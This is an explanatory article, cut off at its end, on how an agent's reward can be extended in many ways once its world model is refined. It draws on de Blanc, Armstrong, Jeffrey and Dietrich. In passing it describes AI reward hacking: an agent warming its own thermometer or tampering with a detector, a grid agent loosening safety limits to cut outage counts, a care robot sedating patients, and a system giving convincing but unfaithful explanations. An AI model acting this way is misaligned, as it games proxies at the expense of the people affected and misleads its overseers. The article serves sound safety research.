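# Underdetermination of reward extensions when an agent's world model is refined

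## World models, refinements and what it means to extend a reward

The underdetermination of reward extensions is a problem in decision theory and AI safety research. An agent, whether a person or a program, usually has a goal defined in terms of some picture of the world. When a better picture replaces the old one, the goal can be extended in several ways. These extensions all match the original goal wherever it applied, but they differ on situations the old picture left out, so they can recommend different actions. Researchers have proposed choosing the simplest extension, guarding against the worst case, averaging over the extensions, or asking people. It is less clear whether any of these rules can be justified without already assuming which extension is right.

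### Rewards, utilities and world models

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains agents by scoring what they do, a goal takes the form of a reward function. This function assigns a number to each possible experience, as Abel and Ho (2026) explain in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, and the agent tries to accumulate as much reward as it can. Economists and decision theorists use a utility function in much the same way. It assigns a number to each outcome, and the agent picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of those numbers weighted by how likely each outcome is.

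The usual defence of putting goals into numbers is a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which Levine (2026) restates in *Math for AI safety*. Call a probability distribution over outcomes a lottery. Suppose an agent can compare any two lotteries, that its preferences never run in a circle, that small changes in probability cause no abrupt reversals, and that mixing the same third lottery into both sides of a comparison leaves the preference as it was. Then there is a utility function u such that the agent weakly prefers lottery L to lottery K exactly when

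Σ L(ω)u(ω) ≥ Σ K(ω)u(ω),

where the sums run over all outcomes ω. The preferences determine u only up to scale: multiply it by a positive number, add a constant, and every preference stays the same. For this reason Abel and Ho hold that a bare number, such as a utility of 4.3, means nothing until one knows which preferences it helps to express.

Rescaling a utility function doesn't change the preferences it expresses, and this freedom to rescale is not why extensions are underdetermined. Suppose the old utility function gives 0 to one situation and 1 to another. Every extension keeps those two values, and the only rescaling that preserves both is multiplying by 1 and adding 0. Two extensions that differ anywhere therefore express different preferences.

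An agent also needs a way to predict the effects of its actions, now called a world model. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, finds the term ambiguous because people apply it to learned simulators, video generators and much else. Here, a world model, or ontology, means only the set of features, possible situations and probabilities that an agent uses to describe and predict its world. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent that does well enough on a sufficiently diverse set of goals, in environments it can fully observe, must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment.

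Formal treatments tend to fix either the world model or the reward function. Levine keeps the world model fixed while the agent's beliefs change within it, and adds in a footnote that real agents revise the model too. Zhu takes the reward function as given. The problem arises when the model changes and the reward has to be extended to fit it.

### De Blanc's statement of the problem

The standard example comes from *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011). An agent taught classical physics has the goal of keeping a region of space at a particular temperature. In its model, temperature depends on the movement of atoms, so its utility function does too. Suppose the agent then switches to a quantum model. Atoms are not clearly defined objects in the new model, which may not refer to them at all. The utility function takes atoms as input, and the new model doesn't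 supply them. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, which the agent has to resolve before it can make plans.

An obvious reply is that the thermometer still works. De Blanc considers a general version of this escape, which is to define utility on the agent's percepts, the inputs from its sensors. The set of possible input sequences stays the same whatever theory the agent holds about their causes. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of a universal agent, works this way: it maximises the values arriving on a reward channel. De Blanc finds the approach unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent care about changes in its environment, for which the signal is only a proxy, and one that the agent may try to manipulate. An agent with a goal about thermometer readings could score perfectly by warming the thermometer. (De Blanc's own proposal was an algorithm for translating between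 small models, which he described as ad hoc.)

The agents discussed in 2011 were hypothetical. *OPINE-World* (2026) describes a working agent built for ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive games. The agent infers object types, properties and relations from what it observes, while keeping a set of candidate goals and unresolved hypotheses about the reward.

A concept can also break down without a revolution in physics. In *Concept Extrapolation*, Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023) give the example of death, which people before the twentieth century defined as the heart stopping. This definition worked because a stopped heart was accompanied by permanent unresponsiveness and a decaying brain. Then surgeons learned to stop a patient's heart during an operation and have the patient recover enough to be up the next day. A police AI that used the old definition would arrest heart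 transplant surgeons. Franklin and colleagues call this kind of breakdown model splintering, or value splintering or reward splintering when it makes a goal or reward function invalid.

*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2025) gives a thought experiment about AI training. Developers train a system to value transparency, which at the time means explaining its reasoning clearly. Later the system becomes able to write clear and convincing explanations that don't reflect how it reached its answer. The original training did not distinguish clear explanations from faithful ones, because nobody had drawn that distinction yet.

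### Models, refinements and extensions

Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote *Concept Extrapolation*, describes the problem in a notation that covers all these cases. A model is a triple, M = {F, E, Q}. F is the set of features. E is the set of environments in which the model is valid, each a combination of feature values. Q is a probability distribution over E, which can be used to predict some features from others.

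For example, in the ideal gas model, F consists of pressure P, volume V, temperature T and amount of gas n. E covers ordinary conditions, in which the gas is thin. Q puts all its probability on combinations that satisfy PV = ncT, where c is the gas constant (chemists write it as R, but here R is the reward).

A refinement is a second model, M∗ = {F∗, E∗, Q∗}, that covers all the old situations, predicts them at least as well, and draws further distinctions or admits further situations. The van der Waals equation gives a refinement of the ideal gas:

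(P + n²a/V²)(V − nb) = ncT.

The van der Waals equation adds two features to the ideal gas law, *a* for the attraction between molecules and *b* for the room they take up, and both vary from gas to gas. According to Lumen Learning's *Non-Ideal Gas Behavior*, a page of chemistry teaching material, *a* is 1.39 for nitrogen and 3.59 for carbon dioxide, while *b* is 0.0391 for nitrogen and 0.0427 for carbon dioxide (with volume in litres, pressure in atmospheres and amount in moles). For one mole at 300 kelvin in a 100-litre tank, both equations give 0.246 atmospheres for either gas, so the corrections hardly matter. In a one-litre tank, the ideal law gives 24.6 atmospheres for both gases, and the van der Waals equation gives 24.2 for nitrogen and 22.1 for carbon dioxide.

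A map q connects the two models. It takes each new situation in E∗₀, a part of E∗, to the old situation it corresponds to. The map is onto E, meaning that every old situation has at least one new counterpart. In the gas example, q drops a and b, so thin nitrogen and thin carbon dioxide map to the same old situation. Dense gas belongs to E∗ but lies outside E∗₀, because the old model was never valid for it.

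Now let R be a reward function on the old model. An extension of R is a reward function R∗ on the new model such that

R∗(e∗) = R(q(e∗)) for every e∗ in E∗₀.

Under the equation, each new situation in E∗₀ gets the same reward as its old counterpart. Armstrong calls a function R∗ that satisfies the equation a refactoring. The equation doesn't constrain R∗ outside E∗₀, so R∗ can take any value there.

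Suppose a controller's original reward subtracts one point for every atmosphere of pressure in its tank. Under the ideal law, pressure equals ncT/V, so nobody had to decide which of the two the penalty was for. In the refined model, one extension penalizes the force on the walls and another penalizes ncT/V. The two penalties agree for thin gas, up to the small error already accepted in the old model, but differ for the one-litre tank. If the penalty is for force on the walls, the controller should choose carbon dioxide over nitrogen and lose 22.1 points instead of 24.2. If it is for ncT/V, the controller loses 24.6 points with either gas, so the choice makes no difference.

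The choice of domain for q affects which rewards the equation fixes. Someone could enlarge E∗₀ to include dense gas and map each dense situation to an old one with the same ncT/V. The equation would then fix the reward for dense gas too, but only because the choice of map had already determined it.

Splits like these do little harm when a concept is used only to describe. *Reward splintering for AI design* gives the example of anterograde amnesia, a condition in which people cannot form new memories. Saying that people with this condition lack "true happiness" might be useful as a description. But if an AI has to maximise happiness, defining it that way removes these people's happiness from the AI's target, and the AI may freely sacrifice it to other goals.

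### A care robot with three rewards

Suppose a care robot received a reward of 1 when a patient was comfortable and 0 otherwise. Its old model had a single feature for comfort. Its new model has two: whether the patient reports being comfortable, and whether the patient's body is calm. The two coincided in every recorded case, so the map q sends "report and calm" to "comfortable" and "neither" to "not comfortable". The two mixed situations, a report without calm and calm without a report, have no counterpart in the old model.

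Reported anxiety and bodily stress can diverge in people in roughly this way. Birdee, Nian and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation of physiological stress as measured by heart rate and blood pressure*, analysed data from 88 healthy adults who practised slow breathing for twelve weeks. Their reported anxiety fell, but measures of bodily stress, taken from variations in heart rate and blood pressure, did not show a matching fall, and the correlations between the two kinds of measure stayed below 0.2 in size. The parallel is loose, since researchers dispute how well heart-rate variability tracks stress, and a healthy sample leaves little anxiety to detect. But a robot with both measurements in its model would still need some way to handle such cases.

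Three extensions of the robot's reward are:

- r1, which gives 1 whenever the patient reports comfort;
- r2, which gives 1 whenever the patient's body is calm;
- r3, which gives 1 only when both hold.

Each gives 1 for a patient with both signs and 0 for a patient with neither, so each fits the old record perfectly. The robot can now take one of three actions. Action A produces the report alone, perhaps by coaxing it out of the patient. Action B produces calm alone, perhaps with a sedative. Action C is a treatment that produces both with probability 0.4 and neither with probability 0.6.

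| Action | Result | Value under r1 | Value under r2 | Value under r3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | report without calm | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | calm without report | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | both (0.4) or neither (0.6) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The robot should do A under r1, B under r2 and C under r3. C has the value 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4 in every column because both of its possible results already existed in the old model, where all extensions must agree. The extensions disagree only on the mixed situations, which more records of the old kind would not contain.

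### Prediction, intention and obligation

"Which reward is the right one?" can mean at least three things, and they are easy to run together.

Which extension a robot will adopt after training on the old cases is an empirical question that can't be answered from the training reward alone. Levine notes that agents trained to maximise a reward often fail to adopt it as their own goal, especially when deployed in surroundings unlike those they were trained in. Robots of this type might end up acting on r1 because reports are easier to detect than calm, but that would give nobody a reason to want r1.

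Design notes or interviews might show which extension the designers meant. They might also show that the designers never imagined a patient who reports comfort with a racing pulse, in which case there may be no fact about what they meant for that patient. Asking them afterwards is also risky because, as Großmann (2026) argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, intentions are not directly observable and are easy to reconstruct in hindsight. Unless something establishes the intention independently of the outcome, almost any harm can later pass as "unintended".

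Another question is which extension the robot ought to use, and even a clear intention may not settle it. The designers may have meant r1 without realising how many patients say they are fine out of politeness. Großmann likewise separates the normative problem of deciding what a system's target should be from the epistemic problem of finding out what people in fact want, and treats the chances of building a system that meets the target as a further matter. A selection principle is a rule for choosing one extension, or for acting when several remain, and it answers the question of what the robot ought to do. Facts about training or the designers' intentions bear on that question only given another premise, such as that a robot ought to do what its designers meant.

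### Four tests for a selection principle

Rules for selecting a reward extension are easy to invent. "Always reward the bodily sign", for example, selects r2. To count as principled, a rule has to pass four tests.

The wording test requires that a rule's verdict not depend on how the models are worded. De Blanc asked for a version of this when he required that a translation between models depend on their structure and not on the labels of their states. The choice of features can matter as much as the choice of labels. The robot's four situations are fully described by "report" and "calm", but also by "report" and "body agrees with report". A rule that picks r2 under the first description and r1 under the second fails the test. So does a rule that treats two reward functions differently when they express the same preferences on different scales.

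A rule must also pass the circularity test, which means it must not assume its answer through its priors or its candidate set. A prior is the probability one gives a hypothesis before looking at the evidence. Anyone who starts with a prior of 0.9 on r2 will finish with 0.9 on r2, since the old record fits all three extensions equally well. The candidate set, the list of extensions that a rule considers, can also assume the answer, but less visibly. The list r1, r2, r3 leaves out a reward for either sign alone, so a rule that considers only this list cannot choose that reward, even though it fits the old record just as well. Großmann makes the related demand that one settle intentions in advance and not infer them from how things turned out.

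A rule passes the relevance test only if something the goal's author cares about justifies it. A rule that always chose the extension that takes the least electricity to compute would fail. It might favour the same extension however one worded the models, and it needn't rely on any prior, but the hospital that set the goal wanted comfortable patients, and the electricity used to compute a reward function has no bearing on their comfort.

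Finally, the verdict test requires the rule to select an action. "Act only when every extension recommends the same action" does well on the other three tests, but in the robot's case it selects none, because r1, r2 and r3 recommend three different actions. Leaving the patient alone is also an action, so it needs a value too.

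## The formal argument that old rewards do not fix new ones

A finer world model can add situations that the old model couldn't represent, like the dense gas in the ideal gas example. It can also split a situation that the old model treated as one, as when "at ease" covers both patients who are awake and patients who are sedated. In both cases, the old reward leaves open what reward to assign, though the choice is wider when the situation is wholly new.

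### Rubes, bleggs and one odd object

Armstrong's main example uses two imaginary kinds of object from Eliezer Yudkowsky. Rubes are red, smooth cubes that don't glow, and bleggs are blue, furred, egg-shaped objects that do. An agent starts with a model that records only colour and texture, and it earns one point for every red object. Every red object it has met is a rube, so this comes to one point per rube. Its model then improves to include shape and glow.

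Write r, s, c and d for the number of red, smooth, cube-shaped and dark objects. Any reward of the form

αr + βs + γc + δd, with α + β + γ + δ = 1,

is an extension of the old one. A rube has all four features, so it contributes α + β + γ + δ, which is 1. A blegg has none of them and contributes 0. The weights needn't even be positive. Armstrong gives the example c + 0.5s + 0.5d − r, which penalizes redness and still gives every rube exactly one point.

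A single furred rube (a red, dark cube with fur) added to the world contributes α + γ + δ, which equals 1 − β.

| Extension | Rube | Blegg | Furred rube |
|---|---|---|---|
| r (count red objects) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| s (count smooth objects) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25r + 0.25s + 0.25c + 0.25d | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| c + 0.5s + 0.5d − r | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The furred rube can have any value. If β is −99 and the other weights are adjusted so that the sum is still 1, one furred rube is worth a hundred ordinary ones. Reward functions that aren't weighted sums add more possibilities. Four yes-or-no features make sixteen kinds of object, the old cases cover two of them, and a reward function can give the other fourteen any values. A reward function could also count every red object except one particular one and fit the record just as well.

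These differences can change what the agent should do. Suppose it can either make a furred rube for certain or take a 50% chance of making an ordinary rube and otherwise make nothing. The gamble is worth 0.5 under either reward, but the furred rube is worth 1 if the reward counts red objects and 0 if it counts smooth ones. The same construction works for any two extensions that value a new object differently. If a gamble over old objects has an expected reward between the two values, one extension recommends the new object and the other recommends the gamble, though the agent may never be offered that choice. If the old rewards are all too high or too low for such a gamble, mixing the new object with an old one brings the required expected reward into range.

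More data of the old kind won't help determine the new reward. Armstrong imagines a world with a billion rubes, a trillion bleggs and one odd object. Adding another billion rubes would only give the same equation, α + β + γ + δ = 1, a billion more times.

New features cause a problem only when features that used to occur together no longer do. Armstrong also considers a model that distinguishes red from reddish-purple and blue from bluish-purple. As long as the reddish objects are all smooth, dark cubes and the bluish ones are all furred, glowing eggs, the natural ways of carrying the reward over still agree on every object the agent will meet.

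Armstrong also gives a less artificial example, in which a driving program learns from recorded trips to the airport. In every recording, the passenger arrived alive and the car was yellow. The recordings alone give the program no more reason to keep passengers alive than to keep the car yellow. Any person would know which mattered, but that knowledge doesn't come from the recordings.

The AI safety researcher Koen Holtman objected that cases like these don't always involve a change of model. For example, a classifier trained on pictures of black cats and white dogs might later be shown a white cat. Its model covered every possible picture from the start, so the model hasn't changed, but the training included no pictures of this kind. Holtman is right that the causes differ and that the difference matters for prevention, since one can keep an agent in familiar surroundings or control how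 its model grows. But the gap in the reward is the same either way, because the training labels fixed the answer for some pictures and left it open for others.

### When an old situation splits

Under Armstrong's equation, every new situation with an old counterpart gets that counterpart's reward, so splitting an old situation leaves no freedom in choosing the new rewards. If "at ease" was worth 10, then "at ease and awake" and "at ease and sedated" are worth 10 each. This assignment, called the pullback, relies on a strict standard for agreeing with the old reward. Someone who assigned 10 to a patient at ease, without ever thinking about sedation, may have been valuing the usual mixture of awake and sedated patients.

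Richard Jeffrey's decision theory makes the less demanding idea precise. In Jeffrey's theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains, people attach value to propositions, meaning descriptions of how things are or might be. No description has to be final, since any of them can divide into more specific ones. If p divides into p₁, p₂ and so on, its desirability is

Des(p) = Σ Des(pᵢ) · P(pᵢ | p),

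the average of the values of its parts, weighted by how likely each part is given p. Jeffrey's characteristic axiom, Averaging, requires that no proposition be better than all the ways it could come true, or worse than all of them.

Suppose that 90% of the patients who are at ease are awake and 10% are sedated. Write a for the value of being at ease and awake, and s for the value of being at ease and sedated. The old value of 10 then requires only that

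0.9a + 0.1s = 10.

The pairs (10, 10), (11, 1) and (12, −8) all satisfy this. To compare them, suppose a patient in distress is worth 0 and a care robot has three options. It can sedate the patient, which always works. It can talk with the patient, which leaves them awake and at ease half the time and otherwise changes nothing. Or it can leave the patient alone.

| Value awake, value sedated | Old mixture | Sedate | Talk | Leave alone |
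|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| 11, 1 | 10 | 1 | 5.5 | 0 |
| 12, −8 | 10 | −8 | 6 | 0 |

With (10, 10), sedating everyone is the best policy, while with (11, 1) it is a poor one, though still better than leaving people in distress. With (12, −8), it is worse than doing nothing. Averaging also does not require wakefulness to have a higher reward than sedation. The pair (9, 19) fits too, since 8.1 + 1.9 = 10, and under that pair the robot should sedate even patients who are awake and content.

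The old value can't determine the new ones because it was the value of a particular mixture, in which a patient at ease had a 0.1 probability of being sedated. A policy of sedating everyone raises that probability to 1, and nobody ever assigned a value to the resulting mixture.

The rarer a part was, the less the old reward constrains it. In this example s = 100 − 9a, so each extra point for the awake patients means nine fewer for the sedated ones. If only one patient in a hundred had been sedated, each extra point would mean ninety-nine fewer. As a part's share shrinks towards zero, the constraint disappears, as it does for the furred rube. This is a problem because a capable agent can make a rare situation common.

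Even the equation 0.9a + 0.1s = 10 may be too strict, because nobody had assigned any probability to sedation before the split. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) extends Jeffrey's theory to agents who refine their values. It requires only that an agent's current value for an option equal the value the agent expects to give that option after thinking it through. The value the agent does arrive at can be higher or lower, so the ward might consider sedation and conclude that "at ease" had been worth 7 on average all along. The paper also assumes that the agent gives some probability to every range of values and probabilities that the parts might turn out to have, so its theory excludes none of the pairs above.

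In the paper's example, an arborist and a baker find a rare orange. At first, each values sharing it exactly as much as fighting over it. Then they notice that there are different ways to share. Once "sharing" is split into these options, the arborist puts a high value on getting the fruit, for its seeds, and the baker puts a high value on getting the rind, for its zest, even though their original values were the same.

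London and Mohseni also prove that refining one's values has positive expected value, because an agent that can see the parts of an option can choose the best part instead of accepting the mixture. This result supports refinement for someone working out their own values, but it carries over less well to a robot that is extending someone else's. If the ward's considered values would be (12, −8) and the robot adopts (9, 19), the robot will choose the sedated part, and the value to the ward will fall from 10 per patient to −8. With its old, coarser model, the robot could not have chosen the sedated part separately.

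### The pullback is a substantive choice

The pullback is the only way of valuing the parts that keeps the average at 10 for every mixture, because if pa + (1 − p)s equals 10 for two different values of p, then a and s must both be 10. It exists for every split situation, and computing it requires only the old reward and the map q from new situations to old ones. These properties can make it seem like the neutral option, one that adds nothing to what the goal's author said.

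But requiring the average to stay at 10 for every mixture means assuming that sedation makes no difference to what matters in a hospital. The designer of the old reward never made that assumption.

Leonard Savage's decision theory, an older rival to Jeffrey's, has a requirement that helps show when the claim would be justified. Outcomes must be, in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "maximally specific in every way that matters for their evaluation". For somebody who likes lemonade better in hot weather, the outcome has to be "I drink lemonade this weekend in hot weather", not just "I drink lemonade this weekend". If the old model's situations met this standard, the pullback would be correct, because any distinction they left out would not matter. Using the pullback therefore amounts to assuming that the old model was already specific enough.

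Often a newly discovered distinction does not matter. A hospital could discover that "at ease" covers both patients admitted on Tuesdays and patients admitted on Wednesdays, and it should give both groups the same value. The pullback does this, because it gives every new state the value of the old state it came from. But for the same reason, it gives sedated patients the same value as other patients "at ease", and the mathematics provides no way to tell the two cases apart. One could still defend the pullback as a presumption that holds until someone gives a reason why a new distinction matters. That defense depends on where the burden of proof should lie, and a mistaken presumption about sedation could do a lot of harm before anyone objected.

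The pullback can also depend on the order in which a model grows. Armstrong describes a training environment in which all the red objects are cubes and all the blue ones are eggs, and a wider world in which colour and shape vary independently. Suppose an agent that sees only colour moves into the wider world first and learns to see shape later. While it sees only colour, its reward is for red objects, and once it sees shape, the pullback goes on rewarding red objects of every shape. Another agent learns to see shape while it is still in training. Its reward could be for redness or for being a cube, and the pullback leaves the reward for a red egg undefined because nothing in the agent's old model corresponds to one. The two agents had the same training and end up with the same model of the same world, but the pullback settles the reward for red eggs only for the agent that learned to see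 shape after leaving training.

Armstrong's remedy is to extend the reward directly from the model of the training environment every time, rather than from the latest extension. The result then no longer depends on the order in which the extensions were made, but that order had also determined which extension to choose, so the choice is open again.

The pullback assigns no reward to wholly new situations, because they have no counterpart in the old model. As a selection principle, it depends on the map q but not on labels, and it needs no prior. Its weak point is the relevance test, because a distinction's absence from the old model is no reason to think the author would ignore it.

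### Dietrich's theorem

Perhaps the requirements of rational choice could fix the new reward even though the old reward can't. Savage showed that if a person's preferences among actions satisfy certain axioms, the person acts as if maximising expected utility with a single probability function. In Savage's setting, an action assigns an outcome to each possible state of the world, and the lists of states and outcomes never change.

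Dietrich (2016), in *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness*, lets the lists of states and outcomes both change, by becoming more complete or finer. In Dietrich's example, a planner is choosing where on an island to build a nuclear power plant. The planner may not have thought of a tsunami at all, or may have thought of one without asking which direction it would come from. Each stage of awareness is a "context" with its own states, outcomes and preferences.

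Dietrich states six axioms, which reduce to Savage's when there is only one context. One of them extends Savage's sure-thing principle, by which the states where two actions have the same outcome should not affect the choice between them. In Dietrich's version this holds across contexts as well as within each one. The theorem is that preferences satisfy the six axioms exactly when the agent maximises expected utility in every context and revises its attitudes by these rules:

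- Outcomes that appear in both contexts keep their utilities up to an increasing affine transformation. That is, U_new = kU_old + m, for some positive k and some m.
- Events that appear in both contexts keep their relative probabilities.
- Certain "objective" probabilities, such as those of coin tosses, stay the same throughout.

Suppose the hospital's old utilities were −100 for death, 0 for distress, 4 for mild unease and 10 for being at ease. Then "at ease" splits into "at ease and awake" and "at ease and sedated", while the other outcomes stay as they were. If we choose the new scale so that death is still −100 and distress is still 0, the rule for utilities requires mild unease to still be 4. The rule does not constrain the utilities of the two new outcomes, because neither was an outcome in the old context. They could be 10 and 10, or 12 and −8, or 300 and −5,000.

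The theorem holds in both directions, so whatever numbers one gives to the two parts, the resulting preferences satisfy all six axioms. An agent could therefore come to prize sedation above everything else, or to abhor it, without violating any of them.

Dietrich's rules are looser than Jeffrey's equation, which at least held the average at 10. In Savage's framework states have probabilities and outcomes do not, and once "at ease" has split it is no longer on the list of outcomes. No weighted average remains to be held at its old value. One could add such a condition, but it would be one equation with two unknowns, which is where the sedation example began. (Dietrich also shows that with several contexts it may be impossible to put all the utilities on a common scale, which is a difficulty for anyone who wants to average them.)

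Much of the other work on awareness growth concerns beliefs rather than values. In *Reverse Bayesianism*, Karni and Vierø (2013) derive rules for updating beliefs when a decision maker discovers new possibilities. One of their axioms is that the ranking of lotteries does not depend on which actions are under consideration, so the agent's attitude to known prizes stays the same while its beliefs change. Under their rule, the old possibilities keep their relative probabilities. If you thought tonight's film was twice as likely to be in German as in French, and you then realise that it might be a drama, not just a thriller or a comedy, German should still be twice as likely as French.

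Steele and Stefánsson argue in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* that even this modest rule has exceptions. Suppose you are unsure whether a film is a thriller or a comedy, and it occurs to you that its language might be easy or difficult. You expect easy language, because you think the cinema's owner is rather simple-minded, and you associate easy language with thrillers. A thriller now seems more likely, relative to a comedy, than it did before. In another example, you see your partner going into your best friend's house and conclude that they are having an affair, until someone suggests that they might be planning your surprise party. A defender of the rule can say that each example contains two steps, first a growth in awareness that preserves the ratios between your old probabilities and then some ordinary learning. Steele and Stefánsson find this ad hoc, because nothing happens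 between the steps that could count as new evidence.

Pettigrew (2022), in *How Should your Beliefs Change When your Awareness Grows?*, adds a case that involves no hidden evidence. You know nothing about Jan's politics, so you give equal probability to liberal, centrist and conservative. Then you learn that there are two kinds of liberal. You might reasonably give equal probability to the four positions, which makes "liberal" twice as likely as "conservative", although you previously considered them equally likely. Pettigrew concludes that growing awareness constrains our beliefs much less than new evidence does.

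These objections also count against Dietrich's rule for probabilities, which closely parallels Karni and Vierø's. The dispute matters little for rewards, though. Even if reverse Bayesianism is entirely correct, it would fix the ratio of the probabilities of "at ease" and "in distress", which were both in the old model, but not how the probability of "at ease" divides between awake and sedated patients, let alone what either outcome is worth.

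### What optimising the wrong extension can cost

Underdetermination matters because different extensions can lead to very different results. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a capable agent with a slightly wrong reward does worse than an agent that knows nothing.

In Marklund and colleagues' model, a designer has a true reward function over outcomes, with values between −1 and 1. The agent gets a proxy reward instead, learns how its environment works, and chooses the policy that maximises the proxy. They compare the resulting true reward with two benchmarks. The first is the best true reward to expect from a policy that uses no information about either the environment or the designer's wishes. Their example is a robot controlled by a random neural network, which falls over and lies there, useless but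 harmless. The second is the best true reward to expect from an agent that knows its environment and competently maximises a reward unrelated to the designer's. This can be much lower because such an agent may rearrange the world in pursuit of something arbitrary. They call a result catastrophic when it falls below a threshold set between the two benchmarks.

Their main theorem gives a minimum for the amount of information about the true reward that the proxy must carry if the agent is to stay above the threshold:

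bits needed ≥ (1/p) × D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2).

Here V† is the threshold, and V̄ and σ̄ are the mean and standard deviation of the true reward from competently maximising the unrelated reward. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different two probability distributions are, applied here to two coins that land heads with the probabilities shown. The quantity p measures how attainable outcomes are. Each outcome has a highest probability with which a fully informed agent could bring it about in a given environment, and p is the largest average of this probability over the possible environments for any outcome.

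The factor 1/p appears because any single good outcome may be out of the agent's reach, so the designer in effect has to supply a list long enough that the agent can reach at least one. For example, if the threshold is 0.5 and V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.001, then D is about 4 bits. If even the most attainable outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being within reach, the designer must convey about 4 million bits. For a realistic coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing a single outcome might take terabytes, and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes.

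They illustrate the danger with software that manages an energy grid. The agent's reward depends partly on the number of outages. Most outages happen because protective equipment shuts down part of the grid when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits. Outages fall, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises. A low number of outages had indicated a safe grid while the limits stayed where engineers had set them, but changing the limits broke that correlation.

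How much does the theorem add to the case for underdetermination? It assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are statistically independent, so that learning the value of one outcome tells you nothing about any other. A second theorem relaxes this a little by letting outcomes fall into known groups whose members all have the same reward, but the groups remain independent of one another. Anyone who thinks that simplicity or similarity can guide the extension of a reward will reject that assumption, because such rules work precisely by carrying information from old situations to new ones. The theorem therefore can't show that no such rule exists. It shows how expensive it would be to do without one, given an agent that optimises hard. (Marklund and colleagues also prove that, under a mild condition, even a very small amount of information is enough to beat the know-nothing benchmark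 if the agent optimises a suitable proxy gently enough.)

The harm from confusing two extensions also depends on which two they are. If the ward's considered values are (12, −8), a robot that uses (11, 1) will still choose conversation over sedation, so the mistake does no harm, but a robot that uses (10, 10) will sedate everyone.

### Rewards defined on sensor readings

So far we have assumed that a reward needs extending when the world model changes. A designer could try to avoid that need by defining the reward on sensor readings, as AIXI does.

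Holtman recommends a similar approach as good design practice, and points out that many machine learning systems already follow it. In this approach, the designer defines the reward only in terms of features that every later model will keep, and limits these to the readings of sensors physically connected to the agent's computer and the commands the computer can send to its motors and other actuators. The agent can then revise its model of physics any number of times.

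Taken literally, the reply succeeds, because a function defined on every possible sequence of readings never needs extending. In Armstrong's formalism, de Blanc's objection that the readings are only a proxy becomes a point about extensions. Suppose the agent has two versions of each feature of a rube, for example whether the object is red and whether the detector reports red. The two always agree in training, so "count the red objects" and "count the reports of red" both extend the training reward, but they no longer always agree once the agent can tamper with the detector. Holtman's advice to use the reports is therefore a rule for choosing an extension, and it doesn't show that there was no choice to make.

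The rule has two merits, which are that it always gives a verdict and that the verdict doesn't depend on how anyone words a physical theory. But it fails the relevance test whenever the author cares about more than the readings. It would be right for some goals, such as keeping a meter within its working range, but not for most.

The reply also assumes that somebody can write down the right function of the readings. If the agent has to learn that function from examples, it will eventually meet a sequence of readings unlike any of the examples, which raises the same problem as the furred rube.

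### A prior that already covers everything

One could also deny the premise by arguing that a sufficiently well-designed agent never changes its world model. Such an agent would start with a prior over every world that a computer program could simulate. On finding evidence against classical physics, it would lower the probability of the classical programs and raise that of the quantum ones. This wouldn't replace its model, since the prior already included both kinds of program. If its reward covered all of these worlds, the reward would never need extending either.

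Armstrong accepts that AIXI would move from classical to quantum physics in this way without difficulty, and regards that as part of the problem. AIXI changes the probabilities of programs with every observation, so nothing in the algorithm would mark this change as special. Nothing would prompt such an agent to become cautious or ask for help when its designers' concepts stopped applying.

The larger difficulty is that somebody has to provide a reward that covers all of these worlds. A designer who thinks in terms of atoms can assign values to the states of a classical program, but would also have to assign them to the states of a quantum program and of every other program in the prior. The designer would still face the original problem of extending the reward, but earlier and with less knowledge. The alternative is to define the reward on the agent's inputs, as AIXI does, but then the objections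 to sensor rewards apply. Armstrong makes a related point about hindsight. Once we know which feature was missing, we can always redescribe the episode as ordinary Bayesian updating on a larger space of possibilities, but this assumes we have already decided what to do about the missing feature, which was the hard part.

It is also unclear whether any prior covers every possibility. Armstrong mentions that physics might allow computations no ordinary program can carry out, in which case a prior over programs would leave out the real world. A common repair is to add a catch-all possibility, "none of the above". In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson doubt that an agent can make sense of a catch-all meant to include every other way the world might be, since the agent would need some grasp of the full range of possibilities to know what was left over. They do allow a more modest version,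 for an agent that suspects it has overlooked something and reserves some probability for that.

The modest version is enough to give a wholly new situation an old counterpart, because discovering the situation now counts as splitting the catch-all. London and Mohseni treat the discovery of new actions in this way. But the catch-all's old value constrains the values of its parts only loosely, through their average. A catch-all worth 0 could split into two equally likely possibilities, one worth 100 and the other −100, and the old value would not help the agent tell which was which.

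### What the argument establishes

Suppose an old reward gives different values to at least two old situations, and a refinement adds at least one situation with no old counterpart. The old reward can then be extended to give the new situation any number as its reward, and any two extensions that give it different numbers disagree about some possible choice. If the refinement also splits an old situation into two parts, each with positive probability, and the old reward has to hold only for the situation as a whole, then one part can have any value, provided the other's value makes up the difference. Neither further observations of the old kind nor Savage's axioms, as Dietrich formulates them, remove this freedom.

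This argument covers only what follows from agreement with the old reward. One extension may still be better than the rest, and training may be more likely to produce some extensions than others. But choosing any one extension, including the pullback, requires a premise that doesn't follow from the old reward and has to be defended on other grounds.

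## Simplicity and natural categories

People choosing among rules that fit the same record usually take the simplest. Some preference of this kind is hard to avoid, because without it an agent couldn't extend its reward to a new object, even one exactly like the old ones.

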